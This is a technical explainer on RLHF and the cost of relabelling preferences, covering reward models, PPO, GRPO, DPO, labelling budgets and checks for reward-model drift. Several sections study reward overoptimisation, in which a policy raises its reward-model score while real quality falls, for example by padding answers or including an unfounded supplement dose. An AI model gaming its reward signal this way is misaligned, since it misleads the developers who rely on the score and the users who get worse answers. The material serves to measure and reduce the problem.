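# Cutting human preference labelling in iterative LLM alignment by reusing labels and adversarial reward training

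## How preference training works and why its labels go out of date

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as helpfulness or tone. A person who would struggle to write the ideal reply to a question can usually tell which of two replies is better. RLHF converts thousands of these choices into a numerical score that a training algorithm can raise. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training on web text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside instruction tuning, which gives a model its question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable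 answers, such as mathematics.

The human choices are expensive, and they concern answers from one particular version of the model. Training on them changes the model, so developers who want to keep improving it tend to go back to their labellers for another batch. Researchers are increasingly looking for ways to make that batch smaller or do without it.

### The three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later work starts from. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

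Preference training begins with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so people write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT) and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. The resulting model is the first "policy", the term for the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

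The next step is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, and people say which they prefer. Two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one, make up a preference pair. The developer trains the reward model on these pairs. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number. OpenAI's labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for this step.

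In policy training, the policy answers a further set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers, so the procedure depends on how well the reward model's scores match the labellers' preferences.

### From choices to scores

A label records which answer won, while the reward model has to produce a number. The link between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ with answers $y_a$ and $y_b$ and a reward model $r$, the probability that a person prefers $y_a$ is

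$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_a)}}{e^{r(x,y_a)} + e^{r(x,y_b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all the preference pairs.

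If the reward model scores two answers 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the model predicts that labellers would choose the higher-scoring answer 82% of the time. If the labeller did choose it, the loss is $-\log 0.82$, or about 0.20. If the labeller chose the other one, the loss is $-\log 0.18$, or about 1.70, and training pushes the two scores together much harder than it would have pushed them apart in the first case.

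A score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, because only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt matter, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would have given the same probability and the same loss.

### The KL penalty

If policy training simply maximised the score, the policy could drift towards whatever odd answers the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from an earlier version of itself, usually the supervised model:

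$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the earlier one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. For a single answer, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the answer's probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy is now ten times as likely to produce an answer as the supervised model was, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 10$, or about 0.23, which reduces a score of 2.0 to 1.77.

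Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The second reason implies that a reward model has a limited range. It is doubtful that the penalty does more than slow the policy down. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that in their experiments it acted much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the quality reached at a given distance. They caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

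### Five ways to train the policy

Several algorithms pursue this goal, and they differ in how heavily they lean on the reward model.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between sampling from the policy and making several small updates on those samples. PPO removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion in each round of updates, typically 20% either way. In RLHF, it also needs a value model, a second large network that estimates the expected reward, so that each update reflects whether an answer earned more reward than expected.

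*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. The policy produces a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that paper), and GRPO rates each answer by how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's average. GRPO puts the KL term directly into the loss instead of into the reward.

DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), does away with the separate reward model and with reinforcement learning. It trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, with the loss

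$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the same Bradley–Terry loss, but an answer's score is now $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

RRHF also trains on ranked answers. It penalises the policy for giving a rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one, and adds a standard imitation loss on the answer with the highest reward. The rankings can come from people or a reward model.

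Rejection sampling is the simplest of the five. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answer as if a person had written it. Some authors also use "rejection sampling" or "best-of-n" to mean returning the highest-scoring answer to the user without any training.

PPO, GRPO and rejection sampling all use the reward model to score answers that the policy has just produced. DPO in its basic form does not, but it still has the problem described below because its preference pairs also come from an earlier policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) note in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that researchers have found the same rise and later fall in quality in direct methods that have no reward model.

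### One prompt over two rounds

Lambert uses the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" to contrast an early model's style with a later one's. An invented but ordinary example with the same prompt can also show how a set of labels goes out of date.

In round one, the policy has just finished supervised fine-tuning and gives one-sentence answers. One answer recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet bedroom. Another suggests trying to relax more. The labeller picks the first because it is more specific. After thousands of similar pairs, the reward model gives higher scores to answers with more concrete tips, which is reasonable given the labellers' choices. Policy training then makes such answers more common.

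By round two, the policy answers with a headed plan that includes numbered steps for tonight, a list of daily habits, a caffeine cutoff and a line about seeing a clinician. The plans contain between eight and twenty tips, and a few of the longest include a supplement dose that has no basis. Labellers haven't judged any of these plans, but the reward model still scores every one by extrapolating from one-sentence answers. Giving higher scores to answers with more tips worked well for those short answers, but it may now rank the worst plan first.

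Stiennon and colleagues found this type of bias in a real reward model. They had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. When the edits also made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the team's two reward models preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A preference for length does little harm while all the candidates are about equally long, but it matters much more once training has started to push the policy toward longer outputs.

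### Distribution shift and overoptimisation

The reward model is trained only on the supervised model's answers, and each RLHF update moves the policy's answers further from them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this growing difference, called distribution shift, as the main problem in RLHF.

Collecting more labels at the start can fail to solve this problem even when the data is unlimited, as Ackermann and colleagues show. No reward model reproduces human preferences exactly, so training finds the closest fit on the answers in the dataset. The closest fit on the old answers generally has different parameters from the closest fit on the new ones, and it can only do as well or worse on the new answers. More labels on old answers make the estimate of the old fit more precise but don't close this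 gap. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly. A model that could would not have this gap, although with a finite dataset it could still be badly wrong about kinds of answer that the dataset hardly covers.

Overoptimisation is training in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality as people judge it stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and they and others have measured the effect in experiments. Definitions differ slightly. Aouad and colleagues use the word only when quality falls as the score rises, whereas Ackermann and colleagues also include cases where quality stalls.

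The two terms are close but not interchangeable, because answers selected for high scores tend to be worse than their scores suggest even without any shift. Gao and colleagues consider a simple case in which the score equals true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. An answer picked for its high score then owes part of that score to noise. If quality and noise have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so quality still rises. Since measured quality eventually falls, simple noise cannot be the whole explanation. Errors that grow as the policy's answers become less like the reward model's training data are an obvious candidate for the rest.

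Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs held back from training. Liu and colleagues warn that this accuracy can stay high however far the current policy has moved, because those pairs, like the training pairs, come from the old policy.

### Wrong labels and labels about the wrong answers

It is easy to say that old labels "go bad", and that runs together two different faults.

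A label is wrong when a careful person, shown the same two answers today, would choose the other one. Some labels are wrong from the start because of haste or disagreement. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, the researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. Other labels become wrong because the world changes. In an example Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, someone asks who the president of South Africa is, and the label favours "Cyril Ramaphosa" over "Jacob Zuma". In 2017, when Zuma was still president, the correct label would have been the reverse.

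The round-one label about sleep is still correct, because the specific sentence is better than the vague one whichever model produced them. But the policy now hardly ever produces either sentence. Most of the ageing that RLHF causes is of this kind. It is more hopeful than a label becoming wrong, which misleads however a developer uses it, because a correct label on abandoned answers still holds information about what people value. The difficulty is applying that information to the new answers.

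### What a developer can do

A developer whose policy has outrun its reward model has four courses open.

1. Buy fresh labels, meaning human preference labels on answers from the current policy. Ouyang and colleagues describe repeating reward model training and policy training in this way for as long as the developer likes, although most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models.
2. Reuse the old labels. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the pairs they already have, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be more likely to produce.
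3. Learn from reference answers, high-quality answers that serve as positive examples. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), the reward model trains to score such answers above the policy's latest ones, while the policy trains to close the gap.
4. Let models label. A capable language model compares the new answers in place of a person, or, where a correct answer exists, a rule does: *DeepSeekMath* kept its reward model up to date on the current policy's solutions to mathematics problems, mixed with 10% of older data.

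## Working out what repeated human labelling costs

A developer who wants to replace fresh labels with something cheaper needs to know what fresh labels cost. For some well-known projects, multiplying the number of labels by the price of each gives a lower figure than one might expect. That figure leaves out much of the real expense, which comes from finding and training labellers, checking their work and waiting for it.

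### Four projects that bought labels in rounds

The best-documented case is OpenAI's summarisation project of 2020. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and listed which models wrote the summaries. They trained four generations of reward models, each on all the labels collected so far. Adding up their list gives cumulative totals of about 10,800 comparisons for the first generation, 41,900 for the second, 47,100 for the third and 64,700 for the last. The labellers came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge.

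By the same count, only about 14,700 of these comparisons (23%) included at least one summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and most of those came in the final round. In about 8,300 of them, both summaries came from the same heavily trained policy. The team had trained these policies against the third-generation reward model, which they also used to demonstrate overoptimisation.

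An earlier OpenAI project had collected labels continuously while the model trained, and it ended with summaries that the labellers liked but the researchers thought poor. Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches and supervised the labellers more closely. Their stated reason was to prevent the same problem, not to keep the reward model current. They admit that they had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample from.

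For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. To speed up collection, they had each labeller rank between four and nine answers to a prompt instead of comparing two. Ranking four answers yields six preference pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the project's 33,000 prompts produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. These pairs were less useful than the same number of separate comparisons, because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Ouyang and colleagues did little relabelling and don't argue for it at length.

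Anthropic argued for repeated human labelling in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The first batch of comparisons, 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, came from a model that had not yet gone through preference training. In the harmlessness comparisons, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. For the next 54,000 comparisons, the team typically generated 16 replies and used a reward model to pick the best. The last 22,000 came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, which the team updated roughly every week for about five weeks.

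Reward models became less reliable at high scores, probably because the training data contained few answers that good. A policy trained to score highly produces exactly the answers that are scarce in that data, so the team labelled the best policy's replies, mixed the new labels with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the newer labels helped for reasons other than adding more data. They trained two policies with identical settings, one on 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and the other on 44,000 drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, which is good evidence that the source of the labels matters. The test doesn't isolate the value of fresh labels, because another third of the mixture came from the best-of-16 system. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their workers improved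 during the project.

Meta's Llama 2 (Touvron and colleagues, 2023) used this approach at a much larger scale. Its developers gathered more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of their chat model. They argued that a reward model quickly loses accuracy if it isn't trained on the latest policy's answers, so they collected new comparisons of those answers before each round of tuning.

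By 2024, repeated relabelling was a standard method. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes it as effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming". All four projects are now several years old, so their label counts are a poor guide to how many labels developers buy today.

### The price of one comparison

Published prices are scarce. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses $0.50 to $1.00 per human-annotated example, a range taken from two earlier studies. It puts a machine-generated example at about $0.001, which is 500 to 1,000 times cheaper.

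At $0.50 to $1 per human-labelled comparison, the 64,832 summary comparisons would have cost between $32,000 and $65,000. Anthropic's 162,000 would have cost $81,000 to $162,000, and a million would cost $500,000 to $1 million. These estimates use a generic price, so the companies' actual bills may differ.

The range of $0.50 to $1.00 per comparison seems low for careful work. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of labeller hours. If that means 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes, and the range works out at $16 to $32 an hour. If it means 5,000 hours, each comparison took between four and five minutes, and the range works out at only about $6.50 to $13 an hour. The project paid labellers by the hour, however many comparisons they completed, so slow and careful labelling cost more per label.

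Expert comparisons can cost far more. In a hypothetical case, a doctor who charges $120 an hour and spends ten minutes checking two medical answers costs $20 per comparison, or 20 to 40 times the generic price. A developer who needs expert labels has a much stronger reason to avoid relabelling than one who asks crowdworkers which reply is friendlier.

More labels also bring diminishing returns. In the summarisation project, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy on held-back pairs by about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. Going from 32,000 comparisons to 64,000 would cost $16,000 to $32,000 at the generic price, and the next doubling would cost twice as much for a similar gain. Anthropic's equal-sized comparison suggests that a developer can get more from the same number of labels by choosing a better source.

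### Training, disagreement and delay

A price per label leaves out the work of making labels usable. Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a small group of labellers before writing instructions for everyone else. New labellers went through paid training, and the team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The team also built its own labelling website, ran a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements over video calls. Each labeller spent 10–20% of their time on questions that others also answered, so part of the budget paid for repeat labels instead of new pairs.

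Repeated rounds add the risk that labellers' standards drift. To check for this, the team included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Labellers preferred the model's summaries at a roughly constant rate. The check takes little extra work, but it uses some labels in every round.

In the summarisation data, two trained labellers gave the same answer 72% of the time. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but tripled the cost of each comparison, so the researchers usually collected one label per pair and labelled more pairs. They also tried dropping less confident labels and labellers with poorer agreement, but neither helped the reward model.

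Bai and colleagues did less quality control. They recruited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and about 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The team judged these workers mainly by the quality of their writing in the conversations and did not check individual labels. They later added workers from Upwork, where hourly pay made it easier to reward careful conversations, although Mechanical Turk was much faster. Researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% on a subset of the summarisation data. Open-ended conversation is harder to judge than a short summary, so the lighter checks may explain only part of that gap.

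More screening does not always produce more agreement either. The labellers whom Ouyang and colleagues screened agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

Fresh labels are probably noisier than the ones they replace, because a better policy produces answers that are harder to tell apart. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a supervised model's summary and a human one. Agreement fell to about 65% on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same policy trained by reinforcement learning.

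Reliable labels could cost more when people agree less often. If every pair has a right answer and two people make independent mistakes at the same rate, 80% agreement means that each person is right about 89% of the time, and 65% agreement means about 77%. A majority vote of three people who are each right 77% of the time is right about 87% of the time. On those assumptions, a developer would need three labels on a hard pair to get nearly the reliability of one label on an easy pair. Real disagreements are also partly matters of taste, which extra labels won't settle.

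Anthropic's reward models showed a similar pattern. The final model matched the crowdworkers' choices on 74% of held-out pairs from the first batch, 70% of those from the best-of-16 system and 67% of those from the latest policies.

Bai and colleagues paid for some comparisons that never reached the reward model, because they discarded those in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. They also raised pay for conversations with the best-of-16 system after workers pointed out that it replied more slowly.

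Repeated labelling also causes delays. Anthropic collected its 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks, or roughly 4,400 a week. At that pace, a developer who wanted 20,000 new pairs per round would wait about a month each time. Larger labelling teams can work faster, as Meta's did, but no one can label a policy's answers until that policy exists. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* cites both the delay and the labour as reasons to look for an alternative.

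### The break-even price of a reference answer

One alternative is to buy human comparisons once and then pay for reference answers, which the reward model learns to score above the policy's latest attempts. Suppose a developer would otherwise run $K$ rounds of labelling with $N$ fresh pairs in each, at a price of $c_{\text{pair}}$ per pair. The alternative needs one round of $N$ pairs plus $M$ reference answers at $c_{\text{ref}}$ each. The two plans cost the same when

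$$K N c_{\text{pair}} = N c_{\text{pair}} + M c_{\text{ref}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{c_{\text{ref}}}{c_{\text{pair}}} = \frac{(K-1)N}{M}.$$

With four rounds of 20,000 pairs each and 20,000 reference answers, the break-even ratio of reference-answer cost to comparison cost is 3. If a comparison costs $0.75, four rounds cost $60,000 and one round costs $15,000. Labelling only one round therefore saves money if the reference answers cost less than the $45,000 difference, or $2.25 each.

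The ratio depends heavily on the plan:

| Rounds | Pairs per round | Reference answers | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 3 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 9 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 12 |

If the same people do both jobs at the same hourly rate, a ratio of 3 means that writing an answer can take up to three times as long as comparing two. If a comparison takes two to five minutes, the writer has six to 15 minutes. That is enough for a sensible reply about sleeping better, but probably not for a fact-checked legal or medical answer. According to *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, reference answers take much more annotation effort than comparisons, so developers would usually have far fewer of them. The last row of the table is the more realistic kind of plan for human-written answers.

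Later rounds in real projects were not all the same size as the first, but the formula still works if $(K-1)N$ is replaced by the total number of pairs bought after the first round. The summarisation project bought about 53,900 pairs after its first reward model, so using 20,000 reference answers instead would have saved money only if each answer cost less than 2.7 times as much as a comparison. Anthropic bought only 22,000 comparisons of outputs from its policies trained by reinforcement learning. Replacing just those with 20,000 reference answers would have saved money only if each answer cost less than 1.1 times as much as a comparison, a price human writers could hardly meet.

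Fixed costs push the other way. If every labelling round also costs $F$ in management, quality checks and delay, the break-even ratio becomes

$$\frac{c_{\text{ref}}}{c_{\text{pair}}} = \frac{(K-1)(N + F/c_{\text{pair}})}{M}.$$

In the four-round example, an extra $10,000 per round raises the ratio from 3 to 5. This assumes the reference answers need no such overhead, which is generous because somebody also has to recruit the writers and check their answers.

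Computing costs are similar under both plans, because both train the policy and update the reward model in every round. They are also usually lower than labelling costs. Wang and colleagues estimate that training on one example costs between $0.00002 and $0.0003 in compute, depending on the model and method. Full reinforcement learning can cost much more. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their larger policy, which would cost roughly $9,600 at the $1.25 an hour that Wang and colleagues give for a current cloud GPU.

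The formula compares prices, but a lower price is a real saving only if the cheaper plan works as well as the other. In the four-round example, a reward model might learn less from 20,000 reference answers than from 60,000 fresh labels, which could lead to a worse policy.

### When the reference answers already exist

Many developers already have reference answers. They may have paid people to write them for supervised fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with its 13,000 or so prompts for InstructGPT, or they may have a public source. The summarisation project had 123,169 Reddit posts, after filtering, each with a summary by the person who posted it. In these cases $c_{\text{ref}}$ is close to zero and the alternative always costs less. The cost of the four-round example falls from $60,000 to $15,000, a saving of 75%.

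Free answers are useful only if they are better than the policy's current answers, and often they aren't. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred their larger policy's summaries to those written by the Reddit posters about 65% of the time, even after adjusting for length. Training a reward model to score the posters' summaries higher would have contradicted the labellers' preferences more often than not.

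The results on a news dataset were even more discouraging, because labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. The researchers looked closely at 20 cases where the preference was strong. In 13, the reference summary left out a key point, and in ten it contained information that was not in the article. Some had both faults. The reference summaries were highlights from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline.

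Paying professionals does not guarantee better answers either. Bai and colleagues hired writers to produce high-quality assistant replies, and crowdworkers preferred the trained model's replies about 57% of the time. They caution that the result may not carry over to real-world tasks and that nobody in the test was trying to make the model fail. Crowdworkers' choices are also an imperfect guide to quality, since they often preferred replies with broken web links during data collection. Still, a reference answer can become outdated as the policy improves, just as a label can. A developer who has to replace the answers halfway through should count them twice in the formula.

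Using machine-written answers reduces the cost to almost nothing. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* used GPT-4's answers to about 20,000 queries in place of human ones, which would cost about $20 at Wang and colleagues' figure of $0.001 per machine-generated example. But a developer who accepts machine-written answers could also accept machine-made comparisons. At the same rate, 60,000 of those would cost about $60, so cost is no reason to choose one over the other.

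### Dividing a budget between answers and preferences

A developer buying both written answers and preference data has to decide how much to spend on each. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published a study of this choice for a simpler pipeline, in which a model first imitates written answers and then trains on preferences or rewards. Raghavendra and colleagues had earlier found that written answers help most when data is scarce and that preferences become more useful as the budget grows. Wang and colleagues asked how precise the split needs to be, and whether a developer can use a small model to find the split for a larger one.

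They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness. They split budgets of up to 15,000 examples between written answers and the second stage, usually DPO, with written answers getting 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They counted a split as near-optimal if its performance was within a chosen tolerance of the best result.

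With a tolerance of 10%, the near-optimal splits covered 55–75% of the possible range for most tasks, but that tolerance is loose. If the best split gives 80% accuracy, any split that reaches 72% counts as near-optimal, and many developers would pay to avoid a loss of that size.

The first experiments treated preference pairs and written answers as equally expensive. Wang and colleagues then fixed the price of a preference pair at $0.001 and priced a written answer at 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that. The range of near-optimal splits generally widened as written answers became more expensive. They consider a ratio of 1 to 2 realistic when a leading language model produces both kinds of data. They also tried a ratio of 0.5 to represent a budget in GPU time, since DPO takes two to three times as long as imitation. The choice of split then mattered much more. On mathematics, the smallest Llama model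 had only one near-optimal split, even with a tolerance of 10%.

They advise trying the five splits on the smallest model in a family, using the full planned data budget, and taking the midpoint of the near-optimal range. On the larger models, the chosen split performed within 5% of the best result in 94.3% of cases. An even split was much less dependable, meeting the 5% tolerance only 20% of the time for Llama models trained for helpfulness, against 95% for the small-model method. The search cost about $2 in GPU time, but it requires the developer to have already bought enough data of both kinds to try every split.

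The performance measures are a reason for caution. Wang and colleagues scored helpfulness with a reward model and summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues had found that ROUGE agreed with labellers only about 50% of the time on summaries from their preference-trained model, no better than chance. The mathematics and instruction-following results used more reliable measures. All the experiments ran the two stages only once, so they give no direct estimate of how to divide money between reference answers and repeated rounds of fresh labels.

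## Measuring whether a reward model still agrees with people

Before paying for more labels or a substitute, a developer needs to know whether the reward model still agrees with people. Four checks can help, listed here from free to expensive: accuracy on old pairs, accuracy on new pairs, calibration, and a comparison of the reward score with an independent judgement as training proceeds.

### Accuracy on old pairs and new ones

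Accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that the labeller preferred. Measuring it on old pairs held back from training requires no new labels. Low accuracy on these pairs is a clear warning, but high accuracy is only weak evidence that the reward model agrees with people about the current policy's answers.

Noisy labels also limit the accuracy a reward model can reach. Aouad and colleagues simulated such noise by having a large reward model sample labels for 300,000 pairs from Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the answer it scored higher. This changed 33.6% of the labels, so a reward model that ranked every pair correctly would have matched only 66.4% of them. The percentage depends on the scale of that model's scores and is not an estimate for human labels. A reward model with 65% accuracy can therefore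 be poor or close to perfect, depending on how noisy the labels are.

The second check measures accuracy on pairs of answers from the current policy, which requires some new labels. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the two results can differ sharply. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. All the labels came from another reward model rather than from people.

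| Training prompts paired with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A developer who looked only at the UltraFeedback column would choose the reward model that does worst on the policy's answers. The even mixture seems to be the best compromise, since it gains about five points on the policy's answers and loses almost nothing on UltraFeedback's. The policy had not yet started preference training, so the gap comes from a difference between datasets, not from drift during training.

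People agree with each other less often about a better policy's answers, so a reward model's accuracy on new pairs can fall even if the model has not got worse.

Accuracy also gives every pair equal weight. Suppose 2% of a policy's sleep plans contain a made-up supplement dose, and the reward model scores those plans above all others. Only about 4% of random pairs include such a plan, so the mistake lowers accuracy by at most four points. But training the policy on this reward would make those plans more common.

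### Calibration error

The difference between two scores also implies a probability that labellers will prefer the higher-scoring answer, such as 82% for a difference of 1.5. The reward model is well calibrated if they do prefer it in about 82% of such pairs.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts predictions into $M$ bins by predicted probability and compares each bin's average prediction with what happened. In the notation of *SWE-RM* (2025), which applies the measure to a reward model for software-engineering agents,

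$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. For preference pairs, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average predicted probability that the first answer wins, and $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of pairs in which it won. Which answer comes first is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* (2026) counts every pair in both orders, with the label reversed the second time.

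Suppose a reward model is 90% confident on 60 pairs and right on 75% of them, and 60% confident on another 40 pairs and right on 60% of them. Its calibration error is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$. Overconfidence matters because policy training uses the size of the scores as well as their order. The harm depends on the algorithm. GRPO rescales scores within each group, which cancels overconfidence that is uniform across answers but not overconfidence about one kind of answer.

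A reward model can have low calibration error without being useful. A model that predicts 50% for every pair has zero error when each pair is counted in both orders, but it cannot rank anything. A developer can also often lower the error by multiplying all the scores by a positive constant, which doesn't change any ranking.

### Following the score and the quality through training

The first three checks examine the reward model at one moment. Overoptimisation develops as the policy changes, so the fourth check tracks both the reward model's score and an independent judgement of the same answers during training. Collecting these judgements from people at dozens of points in dozens of training runs would take a very large number of labels.

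In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided that cost by using the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a simulated annotator and treating its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The team held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each small model, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n selection, and recorded the scores from both the small model and the InstructGPT model as the policy moved away from its starting point.

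The small reward model's score kept rising. The simulated annotator's score rose, peaked and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the annotator's score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values for the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much quality each step away from the start brings, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the benefit. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak gain is 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, and by $d = 5$ the whole gain has gone. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the peak and the distance to it.

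Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt. The formula still fitted when they tested it on up to 60,000 answers per prompt, which raised the KL divergence from about 6 to 10.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count, so quality peaked later and higher. The effect of data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons improved the answers and reduced overoptimisation. Training on the same labelled comparisons four times instead of once did not improve the result, whereas collecting four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

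A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning peaked at different KL divergences, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL for the same improvement. A developer therefore can't apply a KL limit that is safe for best-of-n selection to PPO.

The formula also gives a rough value for relabelling. Suppose the developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

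$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

The last term is the benefit of relabelling, which any method meant to replace fresh labels has to match. It grows slowly, with the move from one round to two adding as much as the move from two to four. Gao and colleagues predicted this but did not run the experiment.

A simulated annotator cannot reveal cases where human labellers choose answers that only look good. In this experiment, both the annotator and the small reward models came from the GPT-3 family, so they may share mistakes, which would not show up as a gap between their scores. The annotator was also trained on people's choices between older answers, so it may be less reliable on the strange answers that heavy optimisation produces, where the experiment relies on it most.

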